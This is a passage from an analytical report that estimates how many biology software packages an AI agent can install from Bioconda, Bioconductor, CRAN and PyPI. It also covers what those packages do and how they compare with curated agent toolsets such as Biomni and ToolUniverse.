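The strict definition is more useful for estimating how much biology software an agent gains from the repositories, because general packages for tables, statistics and charts are often already on the agent's machine, as they were in BixBench3 and Claude Science.

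A repository's own labels aren't enough to identify strictly biological packages. Bioconda includes HEAsoft, NASA's software for high-energy astrophysics. On PyPI, networkx has a bioinformatics label, although it is a general network library that works equally well on social networks or power grids.

### How one program gets several entries

Most of the duplication comes from Bioconda, which repackages software from the other three repositories. It gives Bioconductor packages the prefix "bioconductor-", so ucsc.utils becomes bioconductor-ucsc.utils. Many R packages from elsewhere get the prefix "r-", as in r-aroma.affymetrix. Python packages often keep their names, so cutadapt is listed as cutadapt in both PyPI and Bioconda.

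A program can also appear twice within one repository. In August 2025, Bioconda listed both snakemake and snakemake-minimal, with the same description.

Matching names is an unreliable way to find duplicates on PyPI, because unrelated packages often share a name. Ecosyste.ms' *Papers*, a website that links scientific papers to the software they mention, has matched 9,932 PyPI projects to papers by name. PLINK is a program for analyzing genetic variation, but PyPI's plink is an editor for drawing knots. Three other PyPI packages also share names with well-known biology programs: blast is a music player, kallisto calculates properties of atoms, and bwa sends notifications to services such as Slack and Telegram. Matching Bioconda against PyPI by name would therefore subtract unrelated packages as duplicates.

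A more reliable method is to check whether two packages come from the same git repository. *Breaking the borders* (2018) did this for 12 package repositories, most of them for a single programming language. Only 13 of 23,831 CRAN packages and 442 of 125,732 PyPI packages also appeared in another of the 12. *Intertwining Communities* (2023) found similarly little overlap among five such package repositories, with 4,146 shared libraries out of about 1.1 million projects on GitHub.

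The two studies suggest that CRAN and PyPI have almost no packages in common, but neither covered Bioconda, where overlap should be far more common because repackaging is part of its purpose.

Some packages do the same job as another package but contain new code, so they are counted separately here. Bioconductor often has several packages that would suit a task equally well, according to *Learning and teaching biological data science in the Bioconductor community* (2024). Among the packages that Bioconductor added in April 2026, betterChromVAR is a faster version of an existing package, and immLynx lets R users run a group of Python tools for studying immune receptors. PyPI's GSVA is a Python wrapper for the Bioconductor package of that name. Because of this overlap, an agent with 12,000 packages has far fewer than 12,000 different abilities.

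### The inclusion-exclusion formula

Adding the sizes of two repositories counts every shared package twice. The correction is to subtract the shared packages once:

$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$$

Here |A ∪ B| is the number of distinct packages across the two repositories, and |A ∩ B| is the number they share. In April 2026, Bioconda had 12,321 packages and Bioconductor had 2,418 software packages, for a total of 14,739. If Bioconda carried 2,300 of Bioconductor's packages, the two would have 14,739 − 2,300 = 12,439 distinct packages.

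The 2,300 is only an illustration, but the total must be between 12,321 and 14,739. The lower limit assumes that Bioconda carries every Bioconductor software package, and the upper limit assumes that it carries none.

With four repositories, the formula has more terms:

$$N = S_1 - S_2 + S_3 - S_4$$

S₁ is the sum of the four sizes. S₂ is the sum of the overlaps for all six pairs of repositories, S₃ is the same sum for the four groups of three, and S₄ is the number of packages in all four. The signs alternate because each step overcorrects. For example, S₁ counts a package in three repositories three times. That package also belongs to three pairs, so subtracting S₂ brings its count to zero, and adding S₃ brings it back to one. A package in all four is counted 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1 time.

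Measuring all 11 overlaps would be a lot of work, but most of them should be close to zero. CRAN and PyPI share almost nothing. An R package normally belongs to either CRAN or Bioconductor, and PyPI is for Python. If these three repositories don't overlap with one another, no package can be in three repositories at once, and the formula shrinks to:

$$N \approx |K| + |B| + |C| + |P| - |K \cap B| - |K \cap C| - |K \cap P|$$

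K stands for Bioconda, B for Bioconductor, C for CRAN and P for PyPI. Only Bioconda's overlap with each of the other three repositories remains. For the strict count, each letter should cover only the biological software in its repository.

### Bioconductor's packages inside Bioconda

The number of Bioconda packages with the "bioconductor-" prefix isn't readily available, but anyone could get it by downloading the channel's index file and counting the names. Lists of recent updates don't give a reliable estimate. On Bioconda's page, six of the ten latest updates had the prefix in 2025 and none did in April 2026, probably because updates to Bioconductor packages come in batches.

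By August 2026, R Observatory had counted 4,656 past and present Bioconductor packages of all kinds, 3,810 of them current. The larger number is a rough upper limit on how many Bioconda could have repackaged. Removing all 4,656 from Bioconda's 12,321 packages would leave 7,665 from other sources.

The central estimate subtracts 3,810, on the assumption that Bioconda carries every package currently in Bioconductor and none that have been removed. This leaves 8,511. The high estimate subtracts only the 2,418 current software packages, on the assumption that Bioconda carries no data packages, and leaves 9,903. That is probably too high, because Bioconda has a helper called *bioconductor-data-packages* for downloading and installing Bioconductor's data packages, so it carries at least some of them.

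Subtracting every "bioconductor-" entry and then adding Bioconductor's own list of software packages also excludes the data packages. Bioconductor then contributes only the 2,521 software packages in the November release. The count misses software that is no longer in Bioconductor but that an agent could still install through Bioconda, which should be at most a few hundred packages.

### Removing the supporting packages

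Many of Bioconda's other packages only help biology programs run. Six of the 25 packages in one 2026 Bioconda listing are not biology tools. Three connect Snakemake to its plugins, two are general Perl libraries, and the last is HEAsoft. The August 2025 listing also has six among its 25: three Perl libraries, two versions of Snakemake, and a set of corrections to the channel's index.

Together that makes 12 out of 50, or 24%. But in another Bioconda listing, the first two dozen names in alphabetical order, from 10x_bamtofastq to absense, all appear to be biology tools. A small sample that isn't random can easily mislead. Perl libraries, for example, can't appear this early in the alphabet because their names start with "perl-".

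The 50 packages were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A random sample of 400 would reduce it to about 4 points, and a biologist could probably sort that many descriptions in a day. For now, the low estimate removes 25% of the packages, the central estimate 20% and the high estimate 10%.

The count of Bioconductor's software packages needs a smaller correction. At least three of the 94 packages Bioconductor added in April 2026, including BiocMaintainerApp, are for its own maintainers. The low estimate removes 10% of Bioconductor's software packages, the central estimate removes 5%, and the high estimate removes none.

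### Why dependencies aren't tools

Supporting packages would outnumber the biology programs if the count included everything those programs need. In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics language*, Henriksson (2026) used AI agents to rewrite old biology programs in the programming language Rust. Henriksson asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which programs people use to analyze microbes, and it listed 61, excluding those with graphical interfaces. When asked how many other packages these programs need, directly or indirectly, Codex estimated 2,000 to 3,500.

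That would be 33 to 57 supporting packages for every tool. The figures came from prompting an agent, so Henriksson sensibly warns that they "must be interpreted qualitatively". But even if the true number of dependencies were a fifth of the lower figure, they would still outnumber the tools by more than six to one.

These dependencies don't analyze biological data themselves. Bioconda's perl-net-http, for example, makes low-level web connections. A program may fail without it, but installing it alone doesn't let an agent answer biological questions.

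The ratio can't be applied to all 12,000 biology packages because that would count the same libraries again for each tool, giving at least 400,000 dependencies. R Observatory lists 6,845 CRAN packages that depend on ggplot2 and 3,335 that depend on Rcpp, which connects R to C++. The more tools someone starts with, the fewer new dependencies each extra tool should add.

Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Open Source Software*, started with far more packages and found a far smaller share of dependencies. They matched the software named in 2.4 million biomedical papers to packages in Bioconductor, CRAN and PyPI, then traced all direct and indirect dependencies. Of the resulting 10,208 packages, about 88% were named in the papers, and the other 12% were included only because another package needed them. Many common dependencies, including ggplot2, are popular enough to be named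 in papers too.

### Biology packages on CRAN

CRAN has biology packages that Bioconductor lacks, such as Seurat, which is among the most popular packages for analyzing single cells, according to *The R Language*. CRAN doesn't sort all its packages by subject, but volunteers maintain guides called task views, which list selected packages for a field.

The closest thing to a list of CRAN's biology packages is the *CRAN Task View* by Aubert, Hocking and Vialaneix (2026), which covers genomics, proteomics and related fields. The April 2026 version lists 219 active CRAN packages. At least six of these hold data, judging by their names, and a few, such as hommel, implement statistical methods that work in any field. That leaves about 200 that are strictly biological software.

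The real total must be well above 200, because Aubert and colleagues list only what they consider the most important packages. They leave out anything less than a year old, which excludes the 2026 surge. They also omit phylogenetics (the study of evolutionary trees), statistical genetics and most of ecology. Adding up several task views would help, but a package can appear in more than one, so the sum would need to be corrected for duplicates.

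Brown and colleagues found about 3,200 CRAN packages named in biomedical papers, which is a rough upper figure for the number of biology packages on CRAN. Many are general packages like ggplot2, so the number of biology packages among them is much lower. But some biology packages have never been named in a paper, and CRAN has grown since they collected their data in October 2023.

The central estimate for CRAN is 800, which is four times the floor of about 200 and a quarter of the loose ceiling of 3,200. The high estimate is 1,600. Both estimates are guesses, but CRAN's share of the total is small enough that a better figure would change the result only slightly.

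### Biology packages on PyPI

PyPI is harder to estimate and matters much more. Its projects can carry classifiers, which are standard labels for things like subject and intended users. *An Empirical Analysis of the Python Package Index (PyPI)* (2019) counted 2,050 uses of the "Bio-Informatics" label. It was the most common scientific label, ahead of artificial intelligence with 1,614.

A newer count is hard to get. In *API for querying PyPI trove classifiers*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a user asked how a program could find every package with a given classifier. PyPI's old search function was being phased out, and the newer interface seemed to require each package's name in advance. Another user replied that, as far as they knew, nothing available at the time could do it.

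The label is also an imperfect guide to which packages are biological. Maintainers choose the classifiers for their projects, as PyPI's *Classifiers* explains, so the count leaves out biology packages whose maintainers didn't add the label. It also includes general packages like networkx.

The low estimate is the 2019 figure of 2,050 labeled projects, which assumes no growth since then. The central estimate assumes that the number of labeled projects grew at the same rate as PyPI, which had 311,063 packages in 2021 and 736,344 in March 2026, according to piwheels. Growth by the same factor, about 2.4, would bring the number of labeled projects to about 4,900.

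This calculation ignores any growth between 2019 and 2021, which pushes the estimate down. But much of what people have added to PyPI since then is business software and connectors for AI models, so biology has probably grown more slowly than the index as a whole, which would push the estimate up. It's hard to know which error is larger.

The high estimate instead uses PyPI's October 2026 total, about three times the 2021 figure, which gives 6,100 labeled projects. It doubles this to 12,200 to allow for biology packages without the label.

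A random sample would be much better than any of these. A researcher could draw 10,000 names from PyPI's full list and look up their classifiers. If the central estimate is right, about 67 would have the bioinformatics classifier, enough to estimate the total to within about 24%. The researcher could also read the descriptions to add biology packages that lack the classifier and remove general ones that have it.

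### The low, central and high figures

Nobody seems to have published the share of these CRAN and PyPI packages that Bioconda already carries. It is probably substantial, since Bioconda's bot checks both repositories for new versions. The low estimate uses a share of three-quarters, the central estimate half, and the high estimate a quarter.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bioconda packages | 12,321 | 12,321 | 12,321 |
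| Bioconductor packages in Bioconda | 4,656 | 3,810 | 2,418 |
| Share of the rest that only supports other software | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| **Biology tools from Bioconda** | 5,750 | 6,810 | 8,910 |
| **Biology tools from Bioconductor** | 2,270 | 2,390 | 2,520 |
| Biology packages on CRAN | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Biology packages on PyPI | 2,050 | 4,900 | 12,200 |
| Share of these already in Bioconda | 75% | 50% | 25% |
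| **Biology tools that CRAN and PyPI add** | 560 | 2,850 | 10,350 |
| **Total** | 8,580 | 12,050 | 21,780 |

The total is the sum of the three bold rows above it, with figures rounded to the nearest ten. The central total is about 1.2% of the raw sum of all four repositories.

In the central estimate, Bioconda and Bioconductor supply about three-quarters of the biology software, even though PyPI is far larger. PyPI accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the low and high totals, so a better estimate should start with a random sample of PyPI. Counting the "bioconductor-" names in Bioconda's index would be quicker but narrow the range less.

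The true figure could fall outside the low and high totals, but it is more likely to be near the middle than near either end, because each total combines several assumptions that all push it in the same direction. The true figure is also rising as the repositories grow.

### How the broad definition changes the answer

Brown and colleagues provide the best available count of the software biologists use, because they started with what papers mention. They counted 10,208 packages, of which 1,018 are from Bioconductor, 3,594 from CRAN and 5,596 from PyPI. Papers name about 9,000 of them.

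This is fewer than the strict central estimate of 12,000, although the broad definition should include more. One reason is that Brown and colleagues didn't include Bioconda, so many programs that biologists run from the command line are missing. Another is that thousands of biology packages get little attention. Only about 967 Bioconductor packages appeared in the 2.4 million papers, well under half of its software.

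The result also depends heavily on what "routinely" means. Half of the PyPI packages had four mentions or fewer in 2.4 million papers, which is hardly routine use, and half of the CRAN packages had nine or fewer. If routine use required more mentions than the median for a package's repository, only about 5,000 packages would qualify.

The PyPI figure is also too high because some of the matches are wrong. In the network that Brown and colleagues built, tophat is one of the three most central PyPI packages. Biologists know TopHat as an RNA aligner, but Ecosyste.ms, which uses the same data on software mentions, lists the PyPI package's description as "TopHat Platform". The thousands of papers that mention TopHat almost certainly refer to the aligner. Of the 25 PyPI names with the most papers on Ecosyste.ms, only about six are biology tools. A few others, like scikit-learn, are general packages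 that biologists use, but the list also includes a package called "0" and one called "excel" that Microsoft has reserved. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the matching needs work.

A broader count would include every package that meets either definition. Papers named about 8,000 packages from CRAN and PyPI, and adding them all to the strict central estimate gives about 20,000. The true figure should be well below that, because some of the 8,000 are already in the strict count and others are false matches.

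### Are there "tens of thousands of bioinformatics packages"?

The strict central estimate is 12,000 bioinformatics packages, well below the "tens of thousands" that people often cite. Taken literally, that phrase means at least 20,000, and only the high estimate is slightly above that.

PyPI would need about 20,800 biology projects, or 2.2% of all its projects, for the phrase to be true with the other central figures unchanged. That share is more than three times the central estimate. This is possible, particularly if AI agents are now publishing many small biology packages, but the available evidence doesn't show it.

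A total in the tens of thousands overstates the amount of biological software. Bioconda, Bioconductor's software packages and all of CRAN add up to about 40,000, but that sum includes CRAN packages unrelated to biology and counts many Bioconductor packages twice.

bio.tools is a public registry of software and databases for the life sciences. It had 17,370 entries in September 2020 (*biotoolsSchema*), more than 28,000 in June 2023 (*Making Biomedical Research Software FAIR*), and almost 33,000 annotated tools in 2026 (Mendes, Ienasescu and colleagues, 2026, *bio.tools*).

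The registry is a useful outside check because its contributors count tools rather than packages, but it covers different things. Its entries include databases and web services as well as software, according to Zitnik Lab's *Biotools Registry Tools*, and an agent can't install a web service. The registry also grows partly through semi-automated searches of the scientific literature, which can pick up programs that exist only on GitHub or a laboratory's web page, and perhaps some that no longer work.

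So the registry's 33,000 entries are consistent with an estimate of 12,000 installable packages. They suggest that a lot of biology software exists outside the four repositories, but the total doesn't show how much of it an agent could run. "About ten thousand packages" is a safer description than "tens of thousands" for the software an agent can install from the repositories by name.

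## What the packages do and what the repositories lack

Most of the biology software in the repositories analyzes experimental data. Much less simulates biological systems or designs sequences. An agent can install all three kinds, but installing a package often provides only part of what a method needs. For some AI models, the installed code is a small part, and the agent also needs downloads from other websites or special hardware.

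### Bioconductor's labels

Bioconductor sorts its packages with a system of labels called biocViews. *biocViews*, by Carey, Harshfield and colleagues, defines these as "directed acyclic graphs of terms from a controlled vocabulary". Developers pick labels for their packages from a fixed list, in which general terms sit above specific ones. For example, RNASeq comes under Sequencing, which comes under Technology, which comes under Software, so a package with the RNASeq label counts toward all four.

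In July 2026, Bioconductor's development version had 2,407 software packages with these labels:

| Label | Packages | Share of software |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 918 | 38% |
| Gene expression | 632 | 26% |
| Microarray | 395 | 16% |
| Single cell | 351 | 15% |
| Genetics | 210 | 9% |
| Proteomics | 196 | 8% |
| Metabolomics | 125 | 5% |
| Phylogenetics | 18 | 0.7% |
| Structural prediction | 11 | 0.5% |
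| Computational chemistry | 0 | 0% |

The rows overlap because most packages have several labels. The counts for the nine broad categories directly below Software add up to 7,611, or about three labels per package.

Bioconductor is mostly a collection for measuring genes and their activity. It still has 395 packages for microarrays, an older technology that measures gene activity with a chip. By comparison, it has very little software for protein structure. It has 11 packages for structural prediction, and some of those don't involve proteins, such as HiSpaR, which works out how chromosomes fold.

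When a category is empty, the software may be listed under another. Bioconductor has no packages under computational chemistry, but it has 19 under cheminformatics, including ChemmineR, which compares small molecules.

Another 620 packages, about a quarter, have the Infrastructure label. Many of these, such as Biostrings for DNA and protein sequences, store biological data in a standard form that other packages can use. These are biological in the strict sense, but others, like BiocParallel, only help programs run faster. Leaving out all 620 would lower the central estimate of about 12,000 biology packages by roughly 500.

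Infrastructure also dominates the downloads. According to Bioconductor (2026), BiocVersion, which mainly identifies the Bioconductor release, had downloads from an average of 80,150 distinct internet addresses a month in the 12 months to the end of November 2026. clusterProfiler, a popular package for finding which biological functions a list of genes has in common, ranked 26th, with 29,719. Download counts are a poor guide to what biologists set out to do because installing one analysis package can also install many supporting ones.

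### EDAM, a vocabulary for inputs and outputs

The registry bio.tools uses a different set of labels, called EDAM. Before EDAM, each catalog described tools in its own way, so people had to describe a tool again whenever they added it to a new system. *EDAM* (2013) introduced a shared vocabulary that computers could also read.

EDAM describes a tool by its topic, its operation, its input and output data, and the formats of those data. *Community curation of bioinformatics software and data resources* gives the example of a tool whose topic is proteomics, whose operation is peptide identification, and whose data are mass spectrometry spectra, with Thermo RAW as one of its formats. EDAM has terms for 471 topics, 805 operations, 1,495 kinds of data and 738 formats, according to Ontobee's *Statistics of EMBRACE Data and Methods*.

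The inputs and outputs are probably the most useful part for an agent. If an aligner produces a BAM file (a standard format for aligned reads), the agent can find a possible next step by looking for tools that accept BAM files. biocViews mostly covers fields, technologies and methods, so it is less helpful for connecting tools.

EDAM only helps if someone has filled in the labels. One bio.tools entry from November 2026 had topics, including epigenomics, but no operation or license. *Microbiology Galaxy Lab*, which describes a web platform for microbiology, reports that contributors found tools without EDAM terms and that volunteers then labeled more than 315 tool suites.

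An agent would need more information than even complete EDAM labels provide. *FAIR in practice* examined 13 tools for research on rare diseases and grouped the necessary information by four steps. A computer needs a name to identify a tool, details like its license to select it, signs of quality to validate it, and hardware and software requirements to run it.

### Analysis

Analysis software turns measurements into results a biologist can interpret. A common workflow starts with alignment, followed by either variant calling or expression analysis.

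The aligner bwa turns sequencing reads and a reference genome into a file of the reads' likely positions. Bioconda also carries pybwa, which lets Python programs use bwa. Some packages handle several steps. Rsubread covers alignment, counting and variant analysis, according to Ecosyste.ms' *bioconductor.org "Alignment" keyword*.

A variant caller such as bcftools compares a sample's aligned reads with the reference genome and lists the differences, with a quality score for each. If about half of the reads at one position have a G where the reference has an A, the person probably inherited the G from one parent. If only one read in 40 has the G, a sequencing error is more likely.

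DESeq2 takes a table with the number of reads from each gene in each sample, along with a description of the groups. It produces an estimate of how much each gene's activity differs between the groups and a measure of the statistical evidence. As Bioconductor's description explains, the test uses a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance of a gene's count is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

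Here K is the count, μ is its mean, and α measures how much the gene varies beyond random counting error. If a gene has a mean of 100 and α is 0.1, the variance is 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,100, and the standard deviation is about 33, compared with 10 from counting error alone. A test that ignored the extra variation would often flag ordinary differences between animals as an effect of the experiment.

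### Simulation

Simulation software produces artificial data from assumptions. Researchers can use this data to test analysis programs because they know the right answer in advance. For example, ART produces artificial reads from a reference genome and a description of a sequencing machine's typical errors. A researcher can run an aligner on the reads and count how many it puts in the right place.

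ClonalSim, which joined Bioconductor in April 2026, does something similar for cancer. It produces realistic sets of tumor mutations, some present in every tumor cell and others only in certain groups of cells. It also adds sequencing noise, so researchers can check whether a variant caller still finds the mutations.

Other programs simulate whole populations. With msprime, the user sets the population's size over time, the mutation and recombination rates, and the number of genomes to sample. The program produces the genomes' shared ancestry and the genetic differences between them. Simple cases are easy to check by hand. For a constant population of 10,000 people and a mutation rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per base per generation, the expected difference between two genomes is 4 × 10,000 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0005 per base, or one base in 2,000. Researchers simulate histories that are too complicated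 for such a formula, then compare the results with real genomes.

Molecular dynamics programs simulate the movement of atoms. GROMACS, which conda can install, simulates proteins, lipids and nucleic acids. It takes a starting structure, rules for the forces between atoms, and conditions such as temperature. At each step it calculates the forces and moves every atom slightly, and the output is a record of the atoms' positions over time. A typical step covers two femtoseconds, so simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps.

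### Sequence design

Design software looks for a sequence that meets a given goal. EDAM has an operation for this, which the Human Cell Atlas's copy of the vocabulary defines as designing "a biological entity (typically a molecular sequence or structure) with specific properties".

The most routine example is the design of primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the region a laboratory wants to copy. Primer3 takes the surrounding DNA sequence, the region to copy, and limits on properties such as primer length and melting temperature. It returns pairs of primers and the expected length of the copied DNA.

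DNA Chisel, a Python package, can adapt a gene for use in another species by changing the gene's codons, the three-letter units of DNA that encode amino acids. Because 61 codons encode only 20 amino acids, many DNA sequences encode the same protein, and bacteria use some codons more often than others. A researcher who wants bacteria to make human insulin could give the program the insulin gene and the name of the bacterium. The program returns a sequence that encodes the same protein with codons the bacterium commonly uses.

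Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. ProteinMPNN, an AI model, takes the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone and generates amino acid sequences that should fold into it. It is often used to make enzymes more stable. Its developers released the code on GitHub, so an agent limited to the four repositories may not be able to get the original version.

### Analysis dominates

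No category in the two levels of biocViews below Software covers simulation or molecule design, but Bioconductor has such packages under other labels. At least 15 packages, or 0.6% of the software, are recognizable as simulators by name, including ClonalSim, OncoSimulR and SPsimSeq. The true share is higher because some simulators, such as splatter, have less obvious names. Packages for sequence design include rprimer and openPrimeR for primers and crisprDesign for gene editing.

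A listing of 25 Bioconda packages has a similar balance. Of the 19 that are biology tools, 15 analyze data, three retrieve, submit or read it, and one designs DNA probes for studying mixed samples. None is a simulator. The sample is tiny, but analysis appears to be by far the largest group in both repositories.

The smaller groups may still contain plenty of software, since a researcher needs only one good package to design primers. One percent of the estimated 12,000 biology packages would be 120.

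### Programs, weights and data from elsewhere

Sometimes the missing part is another program that the agent can install. fRagmentomics, a Bioconductor package for studying DNA fragments in blood, has an option that fails without bcftools, which the package doesn't install. An agent with access to Bioconda can install bcftools with one command.

Trained AI models are harder to get. A model's code can't make useful predictions without its weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights often take up gigabytes, which exceeds PyPI's file size limit, so developers usually store them elsewhere. For example, immLynx is in Bioconductor, but the protein language models it uses come from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, so an agent needs access to both.

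Some developers also limit who can get the weights. In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but it gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial use. Agents can sometimes rebuild a biological AI tool that they can't download, but that takes far more work than installing one.

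Reference data can be much larger than the software that uses it. The Python package for Biomni, the Stanford agent, is a 447 KB file, but it downloads about 11 GB of data the first time it runs. Huang and colleagues provide a separate script to set up the large software environment that Biomni needs, because `pip install biomni` doesn't do this.

Biomni's data would fit on most laptops, but some databases wouldn't. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with collections of known sequences and structures, and its full databases take up about 2.6 TB. The machine in BixBench3 has a 500 GB disk, so an agent there couldn't store them even with unrestricted internet access. AlphaFold 2 also has a smaller set of databases, which should be easier to fit.

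### Licenses and remote services

All 25 packages in the Bioconda listing have licenses that permit commercial use, but many important biology programs don't. Rosetta, a widely used suite for modeling and designing proteins, is free for academic researchers, but companies must pay. Biomni's own code has a permissive license, but Huang and colleagues warn that some of the tools and databases it uses have stricter terms for commercial users.

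An agent at a company could install software that the company has no right to use, and the installer might give no warning. Missing license information, as in the bio.tools entry, is therefore a practical problem.

Other packages mainly connect to a service on someone else's computer. drugfindR, another Bioconductor package, searches the iLINCS database for drugs and genetic changes that have similar or opposite effects on gene activity. Installing it gives the agent the search functions, but the data stays on the iLINCS owners' server. The searches stop working if the owners close that server or the agent's network settings block it. Biomni similarly depends on a language model that usually runs on an AI company's servers and requires an account key.

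### Graphics processors and laboratories

Large simulations and AI models often need a graphics processor (GPU), which can do many calculations at once. In January 2026, SBGrid (2026), which distributes structural biology software, added a version of GROMACS that uses CUDA to run on NVIDIA GPUs. GROMACS also runs without a GPU, but a simulation of 500 million steps may then take too long to be practical.

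Claude Science can send jobs like protein folding to a laboratory's own computing cluster or to a paid account with Modal, a cloud company. These jobs can use from one GPU to hundreds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). The agent asks for permission before it uses a new resource.

The repositories cannot supply laboratory work or a company's private data. Primer3 can suggest primers, but someone has to order them and run the reaction. DESeq2 needs counts from real samples. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that travel to a particular organ, used Claude Science to choose targets for its latest experiments. The choice relied partly on the company's private data, and Manifold tests its candidate molecules in living bodies.

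### Boltz-2, part by part

Boltz-2 is an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins and how strongly small molecules bind to them. The user supplies the protein's amino acid sequence and, optionally, the chemical structure of a small molecule. Boltz-2 returns the predicted position of each atom, along with confidence scores. Its code and weights are free for academic and commercial use.

| What a prediction needs | Where it comes from |
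|---|---|
| The Boltz code | PyPI |
| PyTorch and other supporting libraries | PyPI |
| Trained weights | A separate download, the first time the program runs |
| Reference data on chemical components | A separate download, the first time the program runs |
| An alignment of related protein sequences | The user's own file, or a remote server if the user chooses that option |
| A GPU | The agent's machine, a cluster or a cloud service |
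| Confirmation that the prediction is right | A laboratory experiment |

The command `pip install boltz` therefore supplies only the items in the first two rows. The alignment, which is easy to overlook, shows which parts of a protein have changed together during evolution, and this gives clues about which parts touch. Boltz-2 can work without one, but usually less accurately. Making the alignment locally requires large sequence databases, so many users send their sequence to a public server instead, which a company with a secret protein might not want to do.

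An agent in BixBench3 could install the Boltz code from PyPI, but it would probably have to request access to the weights and would have no GPU to run them on. Boltz-2 can run on a CPU, though much more slowly. Running it is easier in Claude Science, because Anthropic has connected Claude Science's agent to Boltz-2 through an NVIDIA toolkit, and the agent can send the job to a machine with a GPU.

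## Curated tool lists compared with the repositories

Biomni comes with 105 software packages, while Bioconda has 12,321, about 117 times as many. These figures are comparable because both are package counts, but most of the numbers that developers advertise for their agents are counts of other things, such as functions or database searches. A single package can contain hundreds of functions. Curated platforms also provide online databases, hosted AI models and laboratory advice that the repositories mostly lack.

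### How Biomni's developers chose its tools

Huang and colleagues started with the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. A language model processed the 2,500 papers in chunks and listed the tasks, software and databases that each study required. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, a news article about the project.

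Huang and colleagues then cut the list down by hand. They kept the fields most relevant to drug discovery and clinical medicine, where they found about 1,900 tasks that came up often. After removing duplicates and anything a short program could do, they had 150 tools, or about one for every 13 tasks. The papers span all 25 fields, but the tools probably don't, because neuroscience, ecology and plant biology aren't among the 16 fields that Huang and colleagues name as kept. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* nevertheless describes the collection as spanning all 25.

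Scientists wrote the tools with help from coding agents that could search the web. Each tool had to have a clear name and detailed documentation, output a log that a language model could easily read, and pass a test written for it. Passing one test is decent evidence that a tool runs, but much weaker evidence than years of use and bug reports. In the documentation for the open-source version, Huang and colleagues say that many of the tools "are not optimized" and invite people to fix or replace them.

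Finally, a task had to be hard enough to need a tool. Huang and colleagues didn't make tools for tasks that a language model could code in a few lines, such as a simple database query. The list therefore leaves out much of what Biomni can do. For example, Biomni can presumably translate DNA into protein, but a function for that wouldn't have qualified.

Besides ordinary analysis programs, the 150 tools include some that run AI models, such as one that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein, and others that provide laboratory protocols or specialist knowledge.

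### Why the list also has packages and databases

Huang and colleagues added the 105 packages because biological software "cannot always be simplified into static functions". DESeq2, one of these packages, is an example. A developer could easily write a function that takes a table of gene counts and runs DESeq2 to find the genes that differ between two groups of samples. But a researcher might have three doses of a drug, samples from two laboratories, or measurements from the same patients before and after treatment, and each of these needs a different statistical model. Adding inputs for every such case could make the function nearly as complicated as DESeq2, so it is simpler to install the package and let the agent write the R code for each experiment.

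The agent can use the packages from Python, R or the shell. The open-source version installs slightly fewer packages than advertised. Even in a list of about a hundred packages chosen by one team, some Python packages have conflicting dependencies, so the setup script leaves them out and users must add them by hand.

Of the 59 databases, the large online ones, such as PDB for protein structures and ClinVar for genetic variants linked to disease, have one function each. The function uses a language model to turn a plain-language question into a database query. Huang and colleagues downloaded the databases that had no web interface and converted them into tables, which Biomni downloads with its other data when it first runs.

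Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using only recent papers could cause the model to miss older methods that are still useful but now rarely mentioned. Bioconda has less of this problem because it rarely removes packages.

A curated list is also slow to extend by hand. Huang and colleagues are asking outside scientists to help build the next version, and they offer co-authorship of a future paper for a significant contribution, such as ten or more tools. By comparison, Bioconductor added 149 packages in its November release.

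### Two sets of figures for Biomni

*Science* published the Biomni paper in July 2026. Stanford University reports 150 tools, 105 packages and 59 databases, the same numbers as in the 2025 preprint. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, has the same figures for tools and databases and "more than 100" for packages.

But Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* cites the project's website for 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases, and presents these as the contents of the research environment in the paper. The figures almost certainly describe Biomni Lab, a commercial product that belongs to Phylo, a company the team founded in September 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 82 tools, 68 databases and over 100 packages for Biomni Lab in February, five months before the *Science* paper appeared. The public version of Biomni has also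 moved to Phylo, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026).

It's unclear why the newer product has fewer tools. Phylo may have removed some, merged them, or categorized them differently. Phylo's *Point Biomni at scientific databases, tools, and packages* uses STAR as an example of a tool, although STAR is a package in Bioconda. Moving such programs between categories would change both counts without changing what the agent can do.

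The totals don't settle the matter either. In its launch announcement, Phylo said Biomni Lab had over 300 databases, software systems and analytical tools. The paper's three figures add up to 314, and the website's to 258.

Phylo advises users to check the catalog inside the product instead of a copied list, because the contents change often and depend on the user's plan. The paper's counts are better for a comparison because Huang and colleagues explain how they chose the items. For packages, the choice of source hardly matters, because the two counts, 105 and 108, are nearly the same.

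### ToolUniverse grew from 211 tools to over 1,000

ToolUniverse, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, is a collection of scientific tools that users can connect to a language model or agent of their choice. It has grown much faster than Biomni. It had just over 211 tools in June 2025 (Zitnik Lab, *ToolUniverse*, 2025), more than 600 by that September (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, *Democratizing AI scientists using ToolUniverse*, 2025) and over 1,000 in July 2026 (Zitnik Lab, *ToolUniverse Documentation*).

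Each tool has a name, a description, a list of inputs and a description of its output. For example, ChEMBL_search_similar_molecules searches ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, for molecules similar to a given one. The agent supplies the molecule's name or structure, and can change the minimum similarity (by default 80 on a scale of 0 to 100) and the maximum number of results (by default 20). The search runs on ChEMBL's servers.

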